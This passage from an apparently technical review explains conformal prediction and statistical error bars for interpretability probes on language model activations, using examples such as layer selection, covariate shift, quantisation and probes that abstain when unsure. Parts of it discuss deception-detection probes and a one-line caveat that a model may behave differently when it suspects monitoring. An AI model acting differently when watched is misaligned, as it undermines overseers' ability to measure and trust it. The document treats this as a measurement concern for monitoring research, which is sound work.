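About one calibration set in 17 gives coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) distinguishes the mean coverage across calibration sets, which is all the usual guarantee controls, from the lower tail, which shows how often a researcher gets a calibration set with low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

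Researchers with little data can use a higher threshold instead. With 99 reviews, taking the 95th smallest score rather than the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for more than 97% of calibration sets, but makes the prediction sets larger. This calculation assumes that the reviews are independent draws from one population. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability alone is not enough, because without independence the calibration scores may not approach their true distribution, however many there are.

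Observed coverage varies further because the test set is finite too. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives its exact distribution. If we calibrate on 99 reviews and test on the remaining 301, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a result of 86% would not indicate a mistake in the code.

### Coverage for each individual input

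A method can reach its target coverage on average and still fail for every member of some group. If 10% of reviews are sarcastic, prediction sets that are wrong for every sarcastic review and right for all the others have 90% coverage. Statisticians call this average *marginal coverage*. *Conditional coverage* would require 90% for each input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

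Without further assumptions, no method can achieve conditional coverage and remain informative. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution. For any review $x$ and label $y$, consider a second population that matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, a draw returns $x$ with label $y$. If $x$ practically never occurs otherwise, its label in this second population is $y$, so the method must include $y$ in the set for $x$ at least 90% of the time. But $n$ draws from the second population include the special case with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and we can make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like. The data therefore look the same in both populations, and the method must include $y$ just as often in the real one. This holds for every label $y$, so the set for $x$ is uninformative.

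The same argument works for every other label. The method can do no better than to ignore the review and output all labels 90% of the time and no labels otherwise. If the label is a number, such as a star rating on an unlimited scale, the expected length of the prediction interval is infinite. The theorem assumes that inputs have a continuous distribution, and texts are discrete, but the same review rarely appears twice, so in practice there is no calibration data for an individual text either.

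Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall, since errors on 0.5% of the population can't exceed 5% of any such subgroup. They proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this, so the prediction sets have to be very large.

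The requirement can be met in practice if the researcher names a few groups in advance. Computing one threshold from sincere reviews and another from sarcastic ones gives each group its own 90% guarantee. Each group needs enough calibration data, though. With fewer than nine sarcastic reviews for calibration, every new sarcastic review gets both labels. Researchers can also calibrate separately by label, as Campos and colleagues describe, which helps when unfavourable reviews are rare. Neither approach guarantees 90% coverage within groups that the researcher did not name.

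### Labels and parameters

Conformal prediction relies on a calibration set that contains many examples of the thing to be predicted, with the correct answers attached. Most interpretability findings have no such examples. A probe's accuracy is a single unknown number that describes a population, and we have no set of earlier accuracies with which it could be exchangeable. Similarly, to calibrate a claim about which attention heads in GPT-2 small belong to the name-finding circuit, we would need other heads whose membership is independently known, and we have none. We can compute the attribution score for a new input directly, so we don't need to predict it, but we can't observe the "true importance" that the score is supposed to measure.

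Fast approximations to slow measurements, such as edge attribution patching, are an exception because the "label" is an effect that researchers can measure but would rather not compute every time. A researcher could swap the activations on 99 prompts, record the approximation's error on each, and build a prediction interval for the real effect on the next prompt.

Distribution-free methods also cannot put a narrow error bar on a probe's estimate that a particular review has a 70% chance of being favourable. That chance is an average for one input, the share of readers who would call the review favourable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for inputs with a continuous distribution, any distribution-free interval for such an average must also contain the individual label at the stated rate. If each reader's verdict is recorded as 0 or 1, an interval from 0.65 to 0.75 never contains it.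 *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about intervals for medians.

### Intervals for an average

Averages over a whole population are much easier. Accuracy is the mean of a quantity that is 1 when the probe is right and 0 when it is wrong. If the test reviews are independent draws from the population, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

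The Clopper-Pearson interval uses this distribution directly. It keeps every value of the true accuracy under which the observed result would not be too surprising in either direction. For $x$ correct answers out of $n$ and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, the lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$ solve

$$\sum_{j=x}^{n} \binom{n}{j} L^j (1-L)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{n}{j} U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

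For 348 correct answers out of 400 and $\delta = 0.05$, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 83.3% to 90.1%, almost the same as the bell-curve interval. The two differ sharply when a probe gets 20 out of 20 right. The standard error is then zero, so the bell-curve interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 83.2% to 100%, which reflects the uncertainty left after 20 reviews much better.

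People often call this interval "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution, but its coverage is usually above 95%, so *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes it as conservative. Some statisticians prefer narrower intervals whose coverage averages 95% over possible accuracies but sometimes falls below that. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) presents their case, but also notes that a researcher can often be rather sure that a count is binomial, which makes it natural to ask why anyone should settle for an approximation. The count is binomial for a fixed probe and randomly drawn reviews, and extra test data are often easy to get, so the wider interval seems a minor drawback.

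Recovery scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so the binomial formula doesn't apply to them. Hoeffding's inequality does. It states that the mean of $n$ independent draws, each between 0 and 1, misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

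For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, $n$ must be at least $3.689/0.005$, which rounds up to 738. A margin of 1 point needs 18,445. The samples must be independent. In the copied-review example, 738 copies would be exchangeable, but their mean would describe only one review. The researcher must also fix the sample size beforehand. Someone who keeps adding prompts until the interval looks good needs a confidence sequence, which a later section explains.

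Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, so it has to be wide enough for the worst one. For the probe's 400 reviews, it gives a margin of 6.8 points, about twice that of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The excess width can be far greater when results vary little. In the MambaVision experiment, the difference between real and shuffled damage on one image lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, which doubles the margin. With 50,000 images and 90% confidence, the bound gives about 1.1 points either way, while Kousar and Zia reported an interval of about 0.03 points either way. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) mentions the empirical Bernstein inequality as an alternative that takes the observed variance into account and still guarantees coverage for finite samples.

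All these intervals require the researcher to know limits on the measured quantity in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a classical theorem by Bahadur and Savage that if a quantity can be arbitrarily large in both directions, no distribution-free method gives a useful interval for its mean. For example, if one prompt in a million had a logit difference of ten million, it would raise the average by 10, and a sample of 738 prompts would almost certainly miss it. Clipping recovery scores to between 0 and 1 solves this problem but changes the estimand to the average clipped score, in which a patch that overshoots to 1.8 counts the same as one that scores exactly 1.

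### Matching methods to findings

| Finding | Suitable method | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| The label of a new input, predicted from its activation | Split conformal prediction | The label, on average over inputs |
| The accuracy of a fixed probe | Clopper-Pearson interval | Accuracy in the population that supplied the test inputs |
| An average recovery score, clipped to between 0 and 1 | Hoeffding's bound or the empirical Bernstein inequality | The average over the stated inputs and interventions |
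| Damage from an ablation compared with a control | The same bounds, with a range of −1 to 1 | The average difference |
| A fast attribution score used in place of real patching | Split conformal prediction | The real patching effect on a new input |
| An attribution score as a measure of "true importance" | Neither family | Nothing, since nobody can observe the true value |
| A head's membership of a circuit | Clopper-Pearson interval for how often repeated analyses on fresh data select the head | The selection rate, which may differ from the head's actual role |
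| Whether the model uses a concept that a probe can read | Neither family on its own | Nothing until an intervention turns the question into a measurable effect |

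## Why internal activations break the exchangeability assumption

Split conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, and intervals for averages require independent data. Running data through a fixed network preserves both properties. Researchers usually break them by how they collect and use activations. They take many tokens from each text, choose the layer where the probe works best, drop the prompts that the model gets wrong, and then apply the probe to other inputs or to an updated model. Most of these practices make the stated uncertainty too small, and some take much more work to correct than others.

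### Tokens and prompts that come in groups

A language model computes an activation for every token, so 50 texts of 40 tokens yield 2,000 activations at each layer. The 40 tokens of one text share a topic, author and style, and attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a probe misclassifies one token in a sarcastic text, it will probably misclassify others in the same text.

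Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. For groups of $m$ members in which any two members have correlation $\rho$, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a sum, which has $m$ variance terms when the $m$ quantities are independent. If they are correlated, it also has $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, each $\rho$ times as large as a variance term. With 40 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 39 \times 0.3 = 12.7$, so the 2,000 tokens carry the information of about 157 independent ones.

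If a probe reads 87% of these 2,000 tokens correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.5 points, but the correct margin is about 5.4 points. Longer texts would barely narrow it, because even with unlimited tokens, 50 texts provide at most as much information as 50/0.3, or 167, independent tokens. Spreading the same 2,000 tokens over 200 texts would provide as much information as about 540 independent tokens.

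With 50 texts, grouping leaves the average coverage of conformal prediction close to 90%, but makes the coverage from a single calibration set much less predictable. The standard deviation of that coverage would be 0.7 percentage points for 2,000 independent tokens. If the correlation between two tokens' chances of exceeding the threshold is also 0.3 when they are in the same text, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points, and roughly one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 86%.

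With very few texts, average coverage also falls. In an extreme case, a researcher has five texts and every token in a text has the same score. The threshold then equals the highest of the five scores, which a sixth text exceeds one time in six, so coverage is 83%.

A random split by token hides these problems because it puts tokens from each text in both the calibration set and the test set. The test then measures coverage on new tokens from texts already in the calibration set. Researchers should split by text and keep every text used to train the probe out of both sets.

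Hierarchical conformal methods use all the tokens but treat the text as the unit. If there are $K$ texts and text $j$ has $N_j$ tokens, each of its scores gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)\,N_j},$$

and the remaining weight of $1/(K+1)$ goes to a score of infinity, which stands for the unseen text. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 90%. In the example it is the 1,836th smallest of the 2,000 scores, where ordinary split conformal prediction would take the 1,801st. This guarantees 90% average coverage for a randomly chosen token from a new text, as long as the texts are exchangeable.

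The prediction sets grow only slightly here, but the method fails with too few texts. With eight texts, the finite scores have a total weight of only 8/9, so every set contains all labels, however many tokens the texts have. The method also leaves the 2.4-point variation between calibration sets unchanged, and only more texts can reduce it.

For averages, the corresponding tool is the *cluster bootstrap*. The researcher draws 50 texts at random, with replacement, from the original 50, keeps all the tokens of each drawn text, and recomputes the accuracy. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval is approximate, has no guarantee for finite samples, and tends to be too narrow when there are few texts.

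Prompts from one template also form a group, but whether that matters depends on the estimand. The GPT-2 small sentences, for example, come from 15 templates. The ordinary interval is correct for the population of sentences that these templates produce, but for the task in general, the sample is only 15 templates. If sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, this sample is equivalent to at most 50 independent sentences. No hierarchical method could use it to build informative 95% prediction sets for a new template, because that takes at least 19 templates.

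Training and test sets can also contain activations from the same dialogue. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning research, which gave 56 instances, one per speaker. They trained probes to predict which of four levels of expertise one speaker had from the other speaker's activations. Their cross-validation balances the four levels across folds, but they don't describe grouping by dialogue, so a dialogue's two speakers could be split between training and test sets. The best probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Even if the 56 instances were only as informative as 28 independent ones, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so sampling error of this kind cannot explain the result. They do warn that the sample is too small to reliably identify the layer and turn at which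 accuracy peaks.

A patching experiment on the same dialogues used a cluster bootstrap that resamples 48 pairs of dialogues. The way the pairs were constructed implies that they reuse 24 dialogues, each appearing in four pairs, so the pairs are not independent either. For patches from a more expert partner, the average effect was 0.65, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.71 that is probably too narrow. Each pair comes from one of eight separate sets of three dialogues. Resampling those sets would account for the dependence, although eight is a small number for a bootstrap.

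### Choosing and filtering with the calibration data

The 79% is also the best result among 20 layers and six turns. When a researcher picks the best layer using the calibration set, that layer wins partly because its calibration scores happened to be low. New inputs have higher scores, so the threshold is too low and the prediction sets miss the correct label too often.

The loss of coverage depends on the number of candidates and the size of the calibration set. If twelve layers were equally informative and their errors unrelated, choosing the layer with the lowest threshold would reduce average coverage from 90% to about 85% with 99 calibration reviews, or to about 88.5% with 999. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real loss is usually smaller. Choosing the token position, probe or regularisation strength in this way has the same effect.

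The simplest repair is to make every choice on separate data, which leaves a smaller calibration set. Researchers who cannot spare the data can aim for higher coverage instead. For $m$ independent calibration examples, the coverage from one calibration set falls more than $\gamma$ below the target with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, a standard result that Pournaderi (2026) restates in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. With twelve candidate layers, the probability that any of them falls that far short is at most twelve times that bound. For 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, $\gamma$ is 5.2 points for twelve layers and 3.9 points for one. A researcher who calibrates all twelve at 95.2% can choose any of them and still have at least 90% coverage with at least 95% probability, but the prediction sets will be larger.

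Filtering prompts by whether the model answers them correctly is a separate problem. Researchers who study how a model does a task have good reason to keep only the prompts on which it succeeds, as Hase and colleagues did with the 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. But if they calibrate on those prompts and then use the probe on all prompts, the calibration set lacks the hard cases. If the model answers 80% of prompts correctly, and the threshold gives 90% coverage on those but 50% on the rest, overall coverage is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 82%. Calibrating only on the model's failures would usually make the prediction sets larger than necessary.

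Applying the same filter to new inputs would restore exchangeability, but it requires knowing whether the model's answer is right, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. The practical fix is to leave the calibration set unfiltered. Vellore and Jha do this in their nearest-neighbour method for BERT and RoBERTa. They keep only correctly classified examples in the pool of neighbours, but this is harmless because the pool comes from the training data.

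Failures to sample a correct answer can limit what coverage is possible. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds prediction sets from answers sampled from a language model. When no sampled answer to a calibration question is right, the method keeps the question and gives it an infinite score. If this happens for 12 of 99 questions, no threshold can push the error rate below 12%. Someone who dropped those questions could report a 10% error rate that the method would not achieve on new questions.

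### Inputs that differ from the calibration set

Researchers often train probes on *contrast pairs*, which are prompts that differ in only one respect. For example, they might train a deception probe on statements that a model makes once when told to be honest and once when told to lie. Such pairs make the concept easy to isolate. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and deception in them is rare and takes other forms. A threshold calibrated on contrast pairs will usually be too low for real conversations, although it could also be too high.

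*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues measured its effect on prediction intervals in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), using 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. Intervals with a target of 90% covered 90.2% of test points from the same population. When they resampled the test points to favour certain values of two of the five input variables, coverage fell to 82.2%.

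Their repair, weighted conformal prediction, gives each calibration example a weight equal to its *density ratio*,

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among the new inputs}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among the calibration inputs}}.$$

An example twice as common in the new population gets twice the weight. For a new input $x$, the method divides each weight by the total $\sum_j w(X_j) + w(x)$ and assigns the new input's share to a score of infinity. It then adds up the shares from the lowest score to the highest and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 90%. With the true weights, average coverage in the experiment rose to 90.8%.

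Weighting costs information, because a few examples now determine most of the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

If 10% of 1,000 calibration reviews are sarcastic but half of the new ones are, each sarcastic review gets a weight of 5 and each sincere one a weight of 0.56. This weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 360, so coverage varies more between calibration sets. Tibshirani and colleagues observed this effect, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes it as a drawback of the method.

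Pournaderi shows that older bounds can exaggerate how much a distribution shift reduces the effective size of the calibration set. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but 1% of the new population, so its density ratio is about 21. Bounds based on the largest ratio treat the calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller. A sharper bound, with a permitted error rate of 5%, depends mainly on the average ratio over the 5% of new inputs where the ratio is highest. The subgroup makes up only a fifth of those inputs, so the average is 5.2.

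A change in how often each label occurs is easier to correct. Half the statements in contrast pairs are deceptive, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in real use. If deceptive statements looked the same in both settings and only their frequency differed, the researcher would need just one weight per label, a correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe for *label shift*. Calibrating separately for each label protects against this shift even when the new frequency is unknown. Both corrections fail if real deception looks different from the deception in the contrast pairs, which is the more worrying possibility.

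### Why weighting is hard in activation space

Tibshirani and colleagues worked with five input variables and knew the true density ratio because they had created the shift themselves. With activations, the ratio is unknown, and each activation has hundreds or thousands of entries.

Small shifts in each entry of an activation add up over many dimensions. Suppose the entries are independent and normally distributed, and the new inputs shift each entry's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to see in any single entry. In $d$ dimensions, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-0.01d}$ of the original. For the 768 entries of a BERT activation, this is about 1 in 2,200, so 1,000 calibration examples would count as less than one. For the 8,192 entries of Llama 3.3 70B, the fraction is below $10^{-35}$. Real activations don't satisfy these assumptions, so the figures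 only illustrate how quickly the effective sample size can shrink.

Researchers also have to estimate the ratio, commonly by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new inputs and converting its probabilities into ratios. In 8,192 dimensions, however, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups totalling up to 8,193 points, even when both come from the same population. Without strong regularisation, it will produce extreme ratios where no shift exists. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss of average coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. In the sarcasm example, if 50% of new reviews are sarcastic but researchers estimate 40%, average coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points.

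The ratio needed for weighting does not exist when some kinds of new input never occur in the calibration population, because no weight can make up for missing examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentence vectors of their four datasets occupied separate regions of BERT's space. If two of these datasets, such as Quora questions and novels, have no activations in common, calibration on one gives no information about the other without further assumptions.

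One way around this is to weight by a summary with few dimensions, such as the text's source, its length or the probe's own output. The ratio is then easy to estimate, but this works only if inputs with the same summary have the same distribution of scores in both populations. For example, fiction about liars might produce the same probe output as an actual lie. If such fiction is common only in real use, weighting by that output would not help.

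Another approach accepts the mismatch and limits the damage. Campos and colleagues give a bound that Barber and others proved in 2023. The researcher fixes weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance, with higher values for calibration examples that should resemble the new input. Coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^{i}), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}.$$

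Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with example $i$ and the new one swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, the swap does not change the distribution, so all the distances are zero and the usual guarantee holds.

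For instance, a researcher might have 900 contrast-pair examples with a distance of 0.3 and 100 labelled examples from real use with a distance of zero. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 27 points. Reducing the weight of the contrast-pair examples to 0.01 lowers the bound to about 2.5 points, but leaves an effective sample of about 119. The distances are unknown in practice, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than as a guarantee. It is also vacuous when the activations of the two populations don't overlap, because the distance is then 1. Since the threshold depends only on the scores, the same argument works with the distance between score distributions, which may be much smaller.

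If correct labels arrive during use, the method can adjust itself. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which replaces the fixed error rate with one that changes after every input:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the share of misses is within one percentage point of the 10% target after 10,000 inputs, however the inputs change. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a run of easy inputs can offset a run of failures on the cases that matter. The method also needs the correct label for each input. Star ratings could supply the labels for a sentiment probe, but for a deception probe someone would have to establish, input by input,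 whether the model had deceived anyone.

### Conformal scores built from internal representations

Activations might also help with shift, if scores computed from them change less between domains than scores based on the model's output. Wang, Kuang and colleagues tested this idea on question answering. They sampled up to 50 answers per question and scored each distinct answer in two equally weighted parts. One part is the share of samples that gave the answer. The other comes from the activations. At each layer $\ell$, they applied the model's output layer to get a probability for every token $y_t$ of the answer, with and without the question $x$, and computed

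$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)}{p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

A high value means the question makes the answer much more likely at that layer. The method sums the values over all layers and rescales the totals among the answers to each question. The rest of the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the error rate averaged 8.7% over five models, against a target of 10%, when the calibration and test questions came from the same pool. When they came from different subjects, the error rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for an existing method based on the model's outputs. The prediction sets were also smaller, with 1.80 answers instead of 2.17.

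The summary of the cross-subject results does not give the target error rate. It was most likely 10%, since at a target of 20% the error rate within one pool was already 16.9%. If so, all five models missed the target, with error rates from 11.0% to 12.8%. The new score reduced the excess error but did not restore coverage, and Wang, Kuang and colleagues do not claim a guarantee under shift. Half of the score comes from the sampled answers rather than from activations.

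Vellore and Jha report larger failures when they computed scores from hidden layers. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the smallest BERT model's coverage of unacceptable sentences fell to zero whenever the permitted error rate exceeded 25%. They attribute such failures to violations of exchangeability, including class imbalance. But imbalance does not violate exchangeability if it is the same in the calibration and test data. Coverage of a rare class can still be poor in that case, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all examples.

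Separate calibration for each label should fix that, and it did improve coverage in several of their experiments. It did not help on one small dataset with three labels, where coverage of the "neutral" label stayed below 50% at every error rate. Having few neutral calibration examples would not explain this, because a label with too few examples goes into every prediction set at low error rates. Either the low coverage was due to chance, since there were only a handful of neutral test examples, or something broke exchangeability. Tuning may have broken it. Vellore and Jha searched over layers, numbers of neighbours and temperatures for each model and dataset, and if the search used the calibration examples, it would have made the thresholds too low.

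### When the model changes

A model can change while its inputs stay the same. Developers fine-tune models on new data and *quantise* them, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They also change the *temperature*, the number by which software divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. Calibration scores from the old version are not exchangeable with scores from the new one.

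In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on four benchmarks, with a target coverage of 90%. They used 12 inference configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. The figures below are averages over the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

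| Benchmark | Same configuration for calibration | Average of the 11 others | Worst of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, the average effect was only a few points. Some models even had excess coverage. Qwen2.5-7B covered 94.6% on DBPedia-14 with mismatched calibration and 90.8% with matched calibration.

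The error can go either way because lowering the temperature raises the correct label's score when that label is behind and reduces it when the label is ahead. For example, if the correct label's logit is 2 below that of its only rival, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the correct label's probability from 12% to 2% and raises its score from 0.88 to 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 set at the higher temperature would then exclude it. On hard benchmarks, the threshold falls among questions that the model gets wrong, so deployment at a lower temperature causes undercoverage. If a model is right more than 90% of the time, the threshold falls among its correct answers, so coverage rises. Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this explanation, since its matched prediction sets on DBPedia-14 contained 0.92 labels on average, which means that some were empty. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that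 predicts the direction of the error.

The audit used output probabilities, so its figures do not transfer directly to probes. Temperature does not change the activations for a given text, and it affects a probe only by changing which texts the model generates. Quantisation does change activations, but the audit does not isolate its effect. Only two of the 11 mismatched configurations in the table differ from the deployed one in precision alone, and the other nine differ in temperature. Apart from quantisation, the audit left the trained weights unchanged, so it did not test fine-tuning, which can change the direction that a probe reads.

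Recalibrating a probe often takes little work. If the labels describe the texts, a researcher can reuse them and needs only computing time to run the same calibration texts through the new model and compute a new threshold. If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, people have to label that behaviour again. The fine-tuning data must not include the calibration texts. Recalibration restores coverage even if fine-tuning has made the old probe useless, but the prediction sets then become large, and the researcher has to train a new probe.

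If nobody knows which configuration will run, the researcher can calibrate under each one and use the highest threshold. On MMLU-Pro, this restored Qwen2.5-7B's coverage to 89.8%, with an average of 6.1 answers per set out of at most ten. The mismatched sets had averaged only 3.5 answers, which made them look more informative, but their coverage was just 67.8%. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, sets averaged 6.0 labels with the highest threshold and 3.5 with matched calibration. A more elaborate method, which infers the likely configurations from the model's probabilities, produced sets averaging 10.8 of the 14 labels. Both methods protect only against configurations that the researcher has listed and calibrated.

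A model may also behave differently when its inputs suggest that someone is monitoring it, and calibration data collected under monitoring is not enough to measure the difference.

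## Error bars for probes

When a probe classifies 87% of its test reviews correctly, a researcher may still want to know how accurate that probe is in general, how accurate another probe trained the same way would be, how uncertain the probe's direction in activation space is, or how far to trust its prediction for one review. Each of these needs its own kind of interval, and one interval can be narrow while another is very wide.

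### What can be uncertain about a probe

Error bars are easy to compute for the accuracy of one fixed probe. Its weights no longer change, so the binomial interval from 83.3% to 90.1% applies. But a claim such as "layer 8 encodes sentiment" is about the training procedure rather than one particular set of weights.

The researcher has to repeat the procedure to measure its accuracy. Suppose five runs, each with new training reviews and a new random seed, give accuracies of 87%, 84%, 86%, 82% and 85% on a very large test set. The mean is 84.8% and the standard deviation is 1.9 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval is about ±2.4 points for the mean and ±5.9 points for the next single run. Both intervals assume that results across runs roughly follow a bell curve. Many researchers use five-fold cross-validation instead, which trains on four fifths of one dataset at a time. Any two of those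 training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the spread between folds usually understates the uncertainty.

A probe's performance can depend heavily on its random seed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report large differences between seeds, especially for nonlinear probes, and recommend training many probes and keeping the best. That is sensible when the goal is a good monitor and the chosen probe is tested on fresh data, but its accuracy then describes that one probe rather than the training procedure. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, reran a published detector of malicious prompts with 50 seeds on each of four language models. The seeds in the released code ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. Four seeds picked at random would do that well less than once in a million times.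 Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but anyone who reruns the detector with a new seed should expect a worse result.

The direction $w$ matters when researchers want to delete it from the activations or steer the model along it. Bayesian linear regression, which Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) use in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, gives a probability distribution for $w$ instead of one estimate. If the rows of $X$ are the training activations, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has a prior variance of $\tau^2$, the covariance of $w$ after seeing the data is

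$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1}.$$

The data reduce the uncertainty only along directions that occur in the activations. With 400 training reviews and 768 entries per activation, at least 368 independent directions don't occur, and the distribution along them is still the prior. Two entries that always rise and fall together cause a similar problem, because the data determine only the sum of their weights. So a researcher can know a probe's accuracy to within a few points and still know little about its direction. Refitting the probe on resampled reviews and comparing the angles would miss part of this uncertainty, because a probe with the usual squared penalty puts no weight on the absent directions in any refit.

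Dakhmouche and colleagues apply the regression to a different problem, predicting each layer from the one before to judge whether a model's answer is right. They measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On Qwen3-8B, their method scored 0.8291 and a probe on the raw activations scored 0.8289, so the Bayesian step added almost nothing for that model.

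For a single prediction, the researcher can check whether the probe's probabilities are calibrated or build a conformal prediction set. The researcher cannot build a useful distribution-free interval around one probability, for the reasons given earlier. People often want a probe that gives a prediction only when the prediction is likely to be right.

### Probes that answer only when confident

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built such probes for Llama 3.1 8B. The model normally reasons in writing before it picks a label for a text. A linear probe takes the activation of the last input token at layer 18 of 32 and predicts that label before the model writes anything. If the probe's highest probability exceeds a cut-off, the system returns the prediction and skips the reasoning. The probe needs no hand-labelled data because its target is the model's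 own eventual output.

On 27 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis and fact verification, the probes reduced the computation needed for inference by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by 1.34 points in the worst case and rose slightly on average. Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether the model would decline to answer. These probes made confident predictions on about 15% of inputs in one dataset of unanswerable questions, 44% in another, and 83% in a set of malicious and harmless requests. More than 90% of the confident predictions were correct. Probes trained to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong did little better than chance.

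In the NeurIPS abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May claim "provable bounds on the estimation error", citing conformal prediction. The conformal guarantee does not provide such a bound, because it applies to coverage over all inputs, including those on which the probe abstains. If abstaining is treated as an empty prediction set, every abstention counts as a miss, and a probe that answers 15% of questions has coverage of at most 15%. If abstaining is treated as a set containing both labels, the unanswered 85% are always covered. The probe then needs to be right on only 5 of the remaining 15 percentage points to reach 90% coverage, so it could be wrong on two of every three questions it answers.

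Ashok and May's experiments don't use the conformal threshold anyway. Their rule takes the lowest cut-off $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{validation examples with confidence} \ge q \text{ and a correct prediction}}{\text{validation examples with confidence} \ge q} \ge 0.9.$$

The left-hand side is an observed accuracy, with no allowance for sampling error. If 20 validation examples lie above the cut-off and the probe gets 18 right, the rule is satisfied. But the one-sided 95% lower bound for 18 out of 20 is only about 72%, and that bound is valid only if the cut-off was fixed in advance.

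Searching over cut-offs makes the problem worse, because the rule sets no minimum number of examples above a cut-off. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time at every level of confidence, so no cut-off should pass. If the probe is right on its most confident validation example, a cut-off just below that example has an observed accuracy of 1 out of 1. The rule therefore accepts some cut-off for this probe at least 80% of the time.

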